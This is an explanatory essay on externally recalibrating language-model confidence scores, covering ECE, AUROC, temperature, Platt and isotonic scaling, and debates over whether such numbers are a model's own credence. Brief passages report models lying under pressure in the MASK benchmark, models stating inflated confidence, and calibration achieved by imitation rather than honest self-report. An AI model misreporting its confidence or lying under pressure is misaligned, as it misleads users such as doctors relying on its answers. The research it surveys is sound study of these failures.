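# Whether externally recalibrated confidence counts as a model's own uncertainty

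## What does it mean to recalibrate a language model's confidence from outside?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. With a little extra work, one can also get an estimate of how likely each of its answers is to be right. These estimates are often wrong, and often in the same direction. To improve them, engineers can retrain the model, or they can leave the model unchanged and use answers they have already checked to fit a small function that adjusts its estimates to match how often such answers were right. Researchers call the second approach post-hoc calibration. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison of such methods, describes it as learning a function g on held-out examples for a frozen model f, then reporting g(f(x)) instead of f(x).

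Suppose a doctor asks a model which of four drugs suits a patient with failing kidneys. The model picks drug B and writes that it is 95% sure. In the hospital's log of the model's past answers, only 70% of those given with "95%" were right. A calibrator fitted to that log replaces the number, and the doctor's screen shows "B, 70%". Who is 70% sure? The model wrote 95%. The calibrator is a curve with two fitted numbers and contains nothing about drugs or kidneys. The engineer who fitted the curve has never seen the question. The doctor may well be 70% sure by now, but only because the screen shows that number.

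Real models can have gaps like the one in the example. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on questions about medical images. The largest Qwen3-VL model, with 32 billion parameters, had a mean confidence of 95% and got 65% of the answers right.

### From logits to a confidence score

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into positive probabilities that add up to one, by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If the logits for the letters A, B, C and D are 1, 5, 1 and 1, and every other token scores too low to matter, B gets a probability of about 95% and the other three letters get under 2% each.

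That 95% is the simplest confidence score, the probability of the answer itself. For an answer several tokens long, the score is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, usually corrected for length because the product shrinks as the answer gets longer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that this is the only confidence signal that exists by construction. All others need some prompting or interpretation.

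Stated confidence is what the model writes, such as "I am 95% sure". The model generates those digits as tokens, like the rest of the sentence, so they need not match the probability it assigns to its answer. It can put 60% on option B and write 95%. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared the two signals in nine models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on some 2,500 questions from the US medical licensing examination in 2024. The typical stated confidence was between 90 and 100 for every model, whether the answer was right or wrong, and barely distinguished the two. The token probabilities were also high, but they distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better.

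One can also ask a model the same question many times, with some randomness in its output, and count how often the same answer comes back. Byun and colleagues got their 95% this way, drawing 20 answers per question. With free-form answers, one first has to group those that mean the same thing. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over those groups. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) gives an example in which 80% of the sampled answers say that a bank's profit rose and 20% say it did not, for an entropy of 0.50. If all the answers agreed, the entropy would be zero.

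Finally, engineers can train a separate predictor on answers of known correctness. It may read either the question and answer or the model's internal activations, and it outputs a probability that the answer is right. The score then no longer comes from the model alone. Pesaranghader and Li make this point about a related but less demanding method, which runs a second, openly available model over the first model's answer and takes the second model's entropy. They note that the result measures the second model's uncertainty about the text, not that of the model that wrote it.

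### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two quite different ways. It is calibrated if it matches frequency, so that of all the answers given 70%, 70% are right. It discriminates if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. The usual measure of miscalibration, expected calibration error or ECE, sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

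ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of group − mean confidence of group|

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a random right answer scores above a random wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Here is an invented log of twenty past answers from the hospital, with three scores that might be displayed for each.

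| | Right answers | Stated confidence | Recalibrated | Same figure for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ten answers | 7 of 10 | 95% | 70% | 55% |
| Other ten answers | 4 of 10 | 80% | 40% | 55% |
| ECE | | 0.325 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | | 0.336 | 0.225 | 0.248 |

Recalibration removes all of the calibration error and leaves the AUROC unchanged. The model got 11 of 20 answers right, so a program that prints "55%" beside every answer is perfectly calibrated on this log, but it is useless to a doctor who wants to know which answers to check. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong; lower is better), accounts for both calibration and how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

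High accuracy doesn't guarantee discrimination either. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of the questions in one test correctly, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.509. The value of ECE depends on how one groups the answers, and Byun and colleagues add that when a model states close to 100% confidence in nearly every answer, most groups hold too few answers to give a reliable estimate.

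### What the add-ons do

An add-on is any component outside the model that produces or alters its confidence score. Add-ons that only alter a score are very small. Temperature scaling divides the logits by one fitted number before softmax. In the example above, a temperature of about 2.06 lowers B from 95% to 70% and keeps it ahead of A, C and D. Platt scaling passes the score through an S-shaped logistic curve with a fitted slope and a fitted shift. Isotonic regression fits a step function whose only constraint is that it never goes down as the original score goes up.

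The differences among these recalibration maps are small, but they matter. In the experiments on small models just mentioned, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model had an ECE of 0.687 for its stated confidence. Temperature scaling lowered it to 0.262 and Platt scaling to 0.030. If a stated confidence is treated as a bare probability of being right, temperature scaling can pull it towards one half but never below, and the small models stated near-certainty about answers that were right about as often as a guess. Platt scaling can go below one half because its curve includes a shift. Isotonic regression did about as well on ECE but merged an average of 20 distinct confidence levels into about five.

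Other add-ons produce their own score. An auxiliary calibrator is a second model, trained to predict from the question and answer whether the first model is right. *A Survey of Calibration Process for Black-Box LLMs* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this approach for commercial systems whose logits outsiders can't see. A probe is a small predictor, often just a weighted sum, trained on the model's activations. Its output often needs a recalibration map too. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested medical probes across 16 combinations of model and writing style. The probes ranked correct statements above incorrect ones, but their raw outputs had a mean ECE of 0.341, which Platt scaling cut to 0.135. A conformal wrapper returns a set of answers, say "B or D", instead of a single number. The sets are sized to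 contain the truth at a rate chosen in advance, such as 90% of the time.

These methods take little effort, which explains much of their appeal. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found a substantial improvement on mathematical questions with only 50 checked answers. In Byun and colleagues' medical tests, Platt scaling cut the average ECE of stated confidence on open-ended questions from 0.419 to 0.042, and no rewording of the prompt reduced it nearly as much. Platt scaling could not improve the AUROC, because a strictly rising curve never changes which of two answers scores higher. Improving it required new information from a detector of answers that ignore the image, which raised the AUROC by 5.3 points on average.

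### Why raw confidence goes wrong

Much of the miscalibration comes from post-training, when developers teach a base model, which has learned to predict text, to follow instructions and give answers people like. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. On average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and ECE by 0.131. The markup that formats a conversation between user and assistant raised ECE a little more. Together, the two increased the average ECE from about 0.06 to about 0.22.

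They also showed the models the same answer twice, once as the assistant's own reply and once as a suggestion from the user, and asked how likely it was to be correct. On a scale of verbal labels from "very low" to "very high", the models' confidence was on average 26.8 points higher when the answer was presented as the assistant's. Because the answer was the same in both cases, the difference did not come from evidence about the answer.

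Incentives are part of the explanation. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model tuned to score well on them does best by guessing. Few developers check how this affects calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures.

The damage from post-training varies, though. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained one 7-billion-parameter model in three ways. They found that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, left the model's confidence before reasoning a misleading guide to which problems were hard, but gave the best signal of the three after reasoning.

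Frontier models show a similar mixture. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the plain version of the task. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that, when guessing who wrote a text, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave an average confidence of 43% and was right 5% of the time, while the Claude models slightly understated their chances. The widest gap comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. Its mean estimate was 62% and its success rate was 10%. Some of that gap probably comes from the selection, which favored conjectures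 whose difficulty the model underestimated, but selection could only have this effect if the estimates were already unreliable.

### Accurate, the model's own, honest

With the machinery in view, the doctor's 70% raises three questions that people easily run together.

A confidence of 70% is accurate if about 70% of the answers displayed at 70% turn out right, even though Drug B either suits this patient or does not. Its accuracy depends on which past answers the engineers pooled. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six commercial models 2,000 medical questions. The average expected calibration error ranged from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. A single curve fitted to the whole log would probably correct the answers on skin too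 much and those on prevention too little, though the confidence would look accurate on average.

Counting right answers can't settle whether the number is the model's own uncertainty. The program that prints 55% beside every answer is calibrated, but nobody would call its output the model's uncertainty, because it would print 55% whatever the model had said. The curve behind the doctor's screen is a harder case. It takes the model's confidence as input, and answers that came with 95% still rank above answers that came with 80%, but the log determines the numbers the doctor sees. How far those numbers are the model's own depends on what makes a confidence belong to a model, and on whether language models have credences, which are degrees of belief that help explain what they do.

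Honesty means saying what one believes, so an honest statement can be false. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a man who honestly but falsely reports a bribe because paranoia has convinced him it took place. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked models factual questions in a neutral setting, took the consistent answers as the models' beliefs, and then checked whether the models contradicted those answers under pressure to lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but were, if anything, less honest. The method needs an independent way to find out what a model believes, and it treats a belief as a yes or no (or a figure) rather than a matter of degree. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a joint statement on research aims, calls honesty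 "operationally undefined" where researchers have no such insight into a model's beliefs.

If the model has a credence about drug B, the 70% on the doctor's screen may or may not match it. Suppose the credence is 95%. The model's "95% sure" was then honest but overconfident, and the 70% is a better guide to the drug but an inaccurate report of what the model believes. Suppose instead that the credence is 70%, and post-training has left the model with a habit of writing "95%" after almost everything. Its statement is then an inaccurate report of its credence, whether or not anything in the model intends to mislead, and the calibrator's number matches the credence only by accident. The hospital's log would look the same in both cases, with 70% of the answers marked 95% turning out to be right.

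## What would make a degree of confidence the model's own?

Both explanations of the model's "95%", honest overconfidence and mere habit, assume that the model is sure to some degree, which not everyone accepts. Keeling and Street (2024) examined that assumption in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. They argued that researchers who write that a model is 75% confident mean it literally, as they would of a person. They also argued that models plausibly have such degrees of confidence, though the evidence is inconclusive. Even if models do have them, in their view, the usual measurements may not track them, so the published figures could be generally false.

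### What researchers mean by a model's confidence

Keeling and Street's running example is whether David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*. A researcher may report that a model has a credence of 75% that he did, based on the model's stated confidence, its repeated answers or the probability of the token "True".

A report that a model has a certain degree of confidence in a claim might be shorthand for something more modest. It could simply restate a token probability, but that reading fits only claims about which token comes next, and researchers also attribute to models confidence in claims about films, medicine and logic. The report could instead mean that one can get a well-calibrated number out of the model, however that number is produced. An engineer who wants to warn users about doubtful answers needs only such a number.

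Keeling and Street reject this engineering reading because many researchers say they want honest models, which report their own state faithfully. These researchers distinguish measuring a credence from eliciting a calibrated number. In their 2022 work on teaching models to put uncertainty into words, Lin, Hilton and Evans warned that "a model could be calibrated by simply imitating a calibrated individual", and that calibration is therefore compatible with a kind of dishonesty. Askell and colleagues had written a year earlier that it isn't enough for a model to imitate the answers people expect from a humble expert. An apprentice who copies an experienced weather forecaster's numbers every morning is as well calibrated as she is, even on days when he privately expects something else.

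These remarks are good evidence about the researchers who made them, but weaker evidence about engineers who fit a curve to a log and never mention honesty. Keeling and Street allow that some attributions may not be literal. Even a claim meant literally can be false, as when astrologers say that Mars makes people quarrelsome.

### An inner state or a pattern of choices

Philosophers and economists disagree about what a credence is even in people. Suppose Ruth is 70% sure that it will rain. Mentalists think this is a real state of her mind, which combines with her dislike of getting wet to make her take an umbrella. Behaviourists think it is a summary of her choices. If she cares only about her average winnings, she will stake £2 to win £1 on rain, because 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1, but she will refuse to stake £3, because 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that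 if a person's preferences obey certain rules (if she prefers A to B and B to C, for instance, she also prefers A to C), one can describe her as maximising expected utility with exactly one set of credences. For a behaviourist, having a credence just means fitting such a description.

Keeling and Street choose the mentalist reading, again because of what researchers do. If researchers had behaviourist credences in mind, they would offer consistent choices as evidence, but they offered self-reports and the frequency of answers. Researchers also say that a model's confidence gives insight into how it processes a question. A behaviourist credence couldn't give that insight, because it only summarises the model's choices and doesn't cause anything. Researchers also compare models with people. Ye and colleagues (2024), for example, liken two equally accurate models to two students who tick the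 same answer, one surer than the other. The comparison presupposes that a computer can be in the same kind of state as a brain. The simplest way to make sense of that is functionalism, the view that what makes something a belief is its role in a system, whatever the system is made of. One can hold this view about credences without holding it about conscious experience.

The point about evidence was fair in 2024, but researchers have since begun to collect choices as well. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 500 cases in each of three fields: patients who might need a test for kidney disease, games of Werewolf (where players try to identify the secret werewolf among them), and social science experiments whose results the models had to predict. For each case, a model answered 16 separate prompts, three asking for a probability and 13 for a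 decision. Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model with one hidden number per case, representing a degree of belief, and tested whether the number inferred from some answers would predict the others. For the most capable models, it ranked the other answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

For the best models, the probability they gave when asked once, plainly, had over 90% of this predictive power, which suggests that their stated confidence is closely tied to what they would choose. But all the decisions were one-off answers about a yes-or-no unknown, and nothing was at stake for the model. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

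In one experiment, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2 each wrote several separate lines of reasoning about the same case and gave a probability several times after each. About half the variation in the answers to a given case came from which line of reasoning preceded them. So a credence, if there is one, may belong to a model partway through a particular conversation, and the same model may have a different one in the next.

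### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that behaviour alone would reveal stable beliefs. To find out whether a person thinks P is more likely than Q, one can offer her a dollar if P or a dollar if Q and see which she takes. A model can't receive the dollar, and it isn't clear that it would care about money if it could. But researchers can read and alter any number inside a model, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose to look for an internal representation of truth, a pattern of activations that marks a claim as true or false, or as likely to some degree, and that the model uses when it produces text.

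They set four standards for such a representation, each of which it can meet to some degree. It is accurate if it is mostly right about settled matters that the model ought to know. It is coherent if it treats "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as opposites, treats two wordings of one claim alike, and, where it comes in degrees, obeys the laws of probability. It is uniform if the same method of reading it works for cities, numbers and job applicants. The fourth standard is that the model uses it. In their example, a prompt describes leaving the house in the rain with a choice of umbrella, newspaper or apple. If researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that representation.

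A probe's accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether it measures the model's own confidence. An earlier group had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, using a list with no negated sentences. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, the accuracy of such probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had picked up something that coincided with truth on the original list.

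The evidence has improved since then. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applied all four standards and found that large models did well on accuracy. Shifting activations along the directions found by the probes reliably changed what the models did. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied material found directions that worked across subjects.

Keeling and Street had raised two doubts about evidence of this kind. First, a probe could predict truth from activations that encoded something like desires, provided the desires correlated with truth. Showing that shifting the activations changes behaviour doesn't exclude this, since changing a desire would also change behaviour. Coherence is better evidence against it, because the strengths of a wish for rain and a wish for no rain need not add up to one. Second, a credence pairs a claim with a quantity, but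 a belief-like state might be a plain yes or no, and moderate coherence doesn't rule that out.

Others doubt that a language model could have beliefs, since all it does is predict the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses a system's goal with the means it uses to reach that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, and they came to track the truth, at least some of the time, as a by-product. Herrmann and Levinstein also argue, in *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025), that whether models have beliefs is an empirical question.

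In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) set a stricter standard. They point out that tracks in the snow carry information about which animals have passed, but the snow knows nothing about animals. Even a state that represents the world need not be a belief. Someone who imagines being a head chef makes no mistake if they aren't one, but someone who believes it does. A belief is defective if it is false, but an internal state in a base model is defective only if it predicts text badly, so on this account base models generally have no beliefs. Fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers can change what these states are for and so make them beliefs.

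The disagreement is over whether a belief must have the function of being true, or whether a state that tracks truth and guides behaviour is enough. Probing a model cannot settle this. But if Hofweber and colleagues are right, the stage of training that can turn a model's states into beliefs often makes its confidence less well calibrated. Tuning would then turn a base model's fairly well-calibrated token probabilities, which are not credences, into credences that are not well calibrated.

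### From "yes" to a credence

Keeling and Street's third claim is about measuring a model's confidence. A stated confidence is one of many the model could have produced, and the spread of repeated answers depends partly on settings that the user chooses. Token probabilities look more promising, but they give the probability of particular tokens rather than the model's credence in a claim.

Hofweber and colleagues propose a way across. Ask the model whether p is the case, add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting and of all the ways of dissenting, and ignore everything else:

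credence in p = P(assent) ÷ (P(assent) + P(dissent))

If "yes" and "sure" together get 63% of the probability, "no" and "never" get 27%, and all other continuations share the last 10%, the credence is 0.63 ÷ (0.63 + 0.27) = 0.70.

Keeling and Street consider practically the same rule and reject it because some of the other continuations, such as "probably" or "unlikely", also express an attitude to the claim. There is no obvious way to combine a 70% chance of "yes" with a 12% chance of "probably". Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out phrases like "I am quite sure that p" so that they can check whether such phrases match the credence. The check would be circular if the phrases helped to define the credence. That is a good reason, but under their rule, a model that gives "probably" 90%, "yes" 7% and "no" 3% also comes out with a credence of 0.70, although it gives a plain answer only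 10% of the time.

The formula also doesn't favour one wording of a question over another, yet models often give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?". Hofweber and colleagues concede that their formula captures only what they call revealed belief, and fails for a model that has learned to lie. This is a serious gap for questions of honesty, because if the model's answer defines its credence, there is no separate credence to compare the answer with.

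### Four criteria of ownership

These philosophers ask whether a model has a credence and how one would recognise it. The doctor has a slightly different question, which is how much of the number on her screen comes from the model. One can divide that question into four.

The model contributes information if its internal states differ between the answers it gets right and those it gets wrong. This is Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy criterion, applied to the model's own answers. It is the least demanding criterion, since even tracks in the snow carry information about what made them.

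The model sets the scale if it fixes the numerical level. Keeling and Street's insistence on a quantity supports this criterion, as does part of the coherence standard. Suppose a state gives 0.7 to rain and 0.3 to no rain. Squaring gives 0.49 and 0.09, which preserves the order of any two claims, but the pair no longer adds up to one. Some of Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that a model can have the order without the level. They put the same choice to models in three ways: act if the probability exceeds one third, act given that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or accept a bet that wins two points or loses one. The right threshold is one third each time. Weaker models' decisions varied with the hidden degree of belief, but the threshold they used depended on the wording and was often higher for the bet. Smolin and Wilder conclude that such models can have degrees of belief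 without holding them as probabilities. In the strongest models, the differences between wordings largely disappeared.

Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use applies here too. The uncertainty has to guide what the model does, such as whether it looks something up, asks a question or declines to answer.

The report standard requires that what the model says about its confidence depend on its uncertainty. It addresses the worry about imitation, because a model that has merely learned which numbers sound right for which kinds of question could be calibrated without meeting it. Herrmann and Levinstein rightly don't include this standard, because they want to measure beliefs in order to check what models say. Uniformity is not among the standards here because Herrmann and Levinstein themselves call it a pragmatic requirement, which makes a representation easier for people to read.

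Something can meet some of these criteria without meeting the others. If someone has painted a thermometer's marks five degrees too high, its readings still rise with the heat, but the painter set the numbers and the thermometer does nothing with the temperature. Suppose Ruth, a pharmacist, feels uneasy about some of the doses she works out, and these are more often wrong than the rest. She recalculates them, but she puts no number on her doubt and tells every customer that she is certain. A gambler might be 90% sure of every horse he backs, bet accordingly and tell everyone how sure he is, although his horses win no more often than others.

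| | Information | Scale | Use | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly marked thermometer | yes | no | no | yes |
| Ruth | yes | no | yes | no |
| Gambler | no | yes | yes | yes |

A colleague who keeps count might say that 70% of the doses Ruth feels uneasy about turn out to be right. He relies on her unease to pick out those doses, and his figure is more useful to customers than her saying "certain", but the 70% comes from his counting.

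### What each side requires

For a mentalist, use is necessary because a credence is by definition a state that helps cause its owner's behavior. Scale is also necessary, because the state must come in degrees that the model itself fixes, at least roughly. Information is not strictly necessary, since the gambler has credences, though bad ones. In practice a mentalist still has to start from information because, as Herrmann and Levinstein argue, an interpreter can't work out what any of a subject's beliefs are without assuming that most of the subject's beliefs about obvious things are true. Report is not necessary for having a credence, since people can hide their doubts, but it is necessary for honest self-assessment.

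A behaviourist also requires use and scale, but looks for both in the model's behaviour. If the model's choices are consistent enough to fit one set of credences, they also determine its level of confidence, whatever happens inside it. If the switching point moves with the wording, as it does in the weaker models, no single number fits the choices. The behaviourist treats the model's statements as further behaviour, with no special authority.

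Sceptics who doubt that models have mental states, whom Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues (2025) call deflationists in *Deflating Deflationism*, often warn that treating models as if they had such states leads to misplaced trust. A sceptic persuaded by the snow tracks would add to the four criteria a requirement that the model's states have the function of being true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If that is right, a model that writes "70%" reports nothing, however closely the digits depend on its internal states, and no model meets the criterion of report. Someone who accepts this argument can still ask whether the model or the calibrator set the level of the number on the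 doctor's screen, because the answer doesn't depend on whether the model believes anything.

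## What does temperature scaling change, and what does it leave as it was?

The hospital's calibrator lowered the model's confidence from 95% to 70% without access to the doctor's question. Two of the four criteria for ownership, information and scale, apply directly to the calibrator. A recalibration map has so few parts that one can trace how each affects the displayed confidence.

### Three maps and how engineers fit them

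Where zᵢ is the model's logit for option i and T is the temperature, temperature scaling gives:

probability of option i = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σₖ exp(zₖ ÷ T)

A temperature T above 1 evens out the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that you can get the same result from the probabilities alone by raising each one to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of the new values.

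A stated confidence comes as one number c instead of a list of logits. Engineers convert it to log-odds, ln(c ÷ (1 − c)), which is 0 for 50%, 2.94 for 95% and −2.94 for 5%. They adjust the log-odds and convert back with the logistic function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ):

temperature scaling: new confidence = σ(log-odds ÷ T)

Platt scaling: new confidence = σ(a × log-odds + b)

Platt scaling has a slope a and a shift b, and temperature scaling is the case where the shift is zero. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) defines isotonic regression, which has no such formula, as the step function that never decreases and has the smallest squared error on the checked answers. In practice, it gives each confidence level the accuracy observed at that level. Where a higher level was less accurate than a lower one, it merges the two and gives both their joint accuracy.

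Engineers usually choose T, or a and b, by minimising cross-entropy on answers they have already checked. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the confidence score gave to what actually happened. If a model gives ten answers at 95% confidence and seven are right, each right answer contributes −ln(0.95) = 0.05 and each wrong one −ln(0.05) = 3.00, so the average is 0.93. At 70% confidence the average is 0.61, the lowest possible for any single confidence level.

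*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), the paper that made temperature scaling popular, reports that fitting the temperature T takes about ten steps of a standard solver, or a fraction of a second. Mattei and Loureiro prove that there is one best temperature as long as the checked set contains at least one wrong answer. If it contains none, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the fitted map makes the model completely certain of everything. An engineer who happened to draw twenty questions, all of which the model got right, would therefore make its overconfidence worse.

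They also show that at the best temperature T, the average loss implied by the model's own probabilities equals its actual average loss on the checked answers. So the checked answers determine how uncertain the tempered model is overall, while the model's logits determine how that uncertainty is spread over options and questions.

They also show that, among all distributions over the options with a given entropy, the tempered one is closest to the model's original by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. They show too that temperature scaling is the only linear map that never changes which option ranks first. Matrix scaling, which is more flexible, computes each new logit as a weighted sum of all the old ones plus a shift, so in a hospital that used it, the doctor's screen might recommend drug C when the model had chosen B.

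### What a rising curve leaves alone

A strictly rising map can't change the AUROC, which is why Platt scaling couldn't improve it in the medical tests. A cut-off of 0.70 on the recalibrated confidence accepts exactly the same answers as some cut-off on the raw confidence, say 0.95, so the hospital has the same sets of answers to choose from. The error rate among the most confident half of the answers, or any other share, stays the same too.

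*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* contains this proof and tests its practical consequences on eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered two sets of multiple-choice questions: ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. Each of the 22 pairs of model and question set had a calibration set of 200 questions.

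In every pair, the median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00, while accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. Larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy was higher, and so closer to their stated confidence, which hardly changed with size. If every stated confidence is above one half and accuracy is below it, temperature scaling can't reduce the ECE below one half minus the accuracy. This limit constrained eight of the 22 pairs. The smallest Qwen model got 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions right, which put the limit at 0.276, and its ECE after temperature scaling was 0.283. Platt scaling, which also adds a shift, reduced it to 0.060.

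The fitted Platt slope was positive in all 22 pairs, so Platt scaling kept the answers in the same order of confidence. For example, Qwen2.5-14B answered a legal question about domestic violence with a stated confidence of 0.90. Platt scaling lowered this to 0.696, just under the cut-off of 0.702, so the system passed the question to a human. The model's answer was wrong. Platt scaling lowered another answer's confidence from 1.00 to 0.94, and the system accepted that answer. A cut-off between 0.90 and 1.00 on the raw scale would have led to the same two decisions.

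Recalibration makes such a cut-off easier to choose, because a threshold of 0.70 can now be interpreted in terms of accuracy. The study also looked for thresholds that would guarantee a limit on the error rate. For each candidate, it counted the errors among the calibration answers above the threshold and computed the highest error rate consistent with that count at 95% confidence, adjusting for the number of thresholds tried. With a limit of 20% errors, only three pairs had a threshold that passed. Qwen2.5-14B could answer nearly all the science questions, with 8.1% errors on the test set, and 43.6% of the TruthfulQA questions, with 14.2% errors. Qwen2.5-7B could answer 93.3% of the science questions, with 10.8% errors. For the other 19 pairs, no threshold passed, so every question had to be deferred.

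No pair passed with an error limit of 10%, partly because the calibration sets were small. If a model gets 16 of 200 questions wrong, its observed error rate is 8%, but the upper bound on its error rate is about 12%. Discrimination was also weak, with a best AUROC of 0.655, and recalibration doesn't improve it. For example, with a threshold carried over from the science questions, Llama3.1-8B's error rate on TruthfulQA was 29.6 points above the 20% limit. After a temperature was fitted to each task, it was 29.9 points above.

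These results cover only multiple-choice questions and models of up to 14 billion parameters, compressed to fit on a laptop. The guarantee also assumes that future questions resemble the calibration questions. The proof about rising maps has none of these limits because it is about arithmetic, so it also applies to a frontier model's stated confidence.

Isotonic regression is a partial exception, since its curve can be flat. Suppose a model gave ten answers at each of three confidence levels, and got 6 right at 0.80, 5 at 0.90 and 9 at 0.95. The middle level did worse than the lowest, so isotonic regression merges them and gives all twenty answers 0.55. On these thirty answers, the AUROC rises from 0.65 to 0.675, because ties replace pairs that were in the wrong order. The merger may help or hurt on new questions, but the hospital can no longer accept the answers at 0.90 and refuse those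 at 0.80. In the worst cases among the 22 pairs, isotonic regression left only one level, so a system had to accept every answer or none.

A Platt map can reverse the order, since nothing in the formula forces the slope to be positive. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* reports an experiment in which models judged their own solutions to mathematical problems as true or false, with the probability of "True" used as the confidence score. For Qwen3-4B on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, the fitted slope was −0.30, so the recalibrated scores ranked the answers in the opposite order to the model's original scores. The model got 94% of the test questions right, so the fit was probably based on few errors, and the negative slope may be an accident of the sample.

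### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score makes it possible to put numbers on the two contributions. If one groups answers with the same confidence, it splits into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy, so it is zero for a perfectly calibrated score. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, and it measures how well the score sorts answers into more and less accurate groups. Both averages are weighted by group size. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy times one minus the overall accuracy, so it does not depend on the confidence score.

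Suppose a model gives 600 answers with 0.95 confidence, of which 70% are right, and 400 with 0.60 confidence, of which 40% are right. Overall, 58% of the 1,000 answers are right.

reliability = 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.70)² + 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.40)² = 0.0535

resolution = 0.6 × (0.70 − 0.58)² + 0.4 × (0.40 − 0.58)² = 0.0216

uncertainty = 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.2436

The Brier score is 0.0535 (reliability) − 0.0216 (resolution) + 0.2436 (uncertainty) = 0.2755. Mapping 0.95 to 0.70 and 0.60 to 0.40 reduces the reliability term to zero and the Brier score to 0.2220. Isotonic regression gives this map directly, and Platt scaling produces it with a slope of 0.49 and a shift of −0.61. The best single temperature, about 3.7, does less well. It moves 0.95 to 0.69 but 0.60 only to 0.53, because temperature scaling can't move a confidence across one half.

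| Confidence shown | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw: 0.95 and 0.60 | 0.0535 | 0.0216 | 0.2436 | 0.2755 |
| Best temperature: 0.69 and 0.53 | 0.0066 | 0.0216 | 0.2436 | 0.2286 |
| Platt or isotonic: 0.70 and 0.40 | 0 | 0.0216 | 0.2436 | 0.2220 |
| A model that always says 0.90 | 0.1024 | 0 | 0.2436 | 0.3460 |
| The same, mapped to 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0.2436 | 0.2436 |

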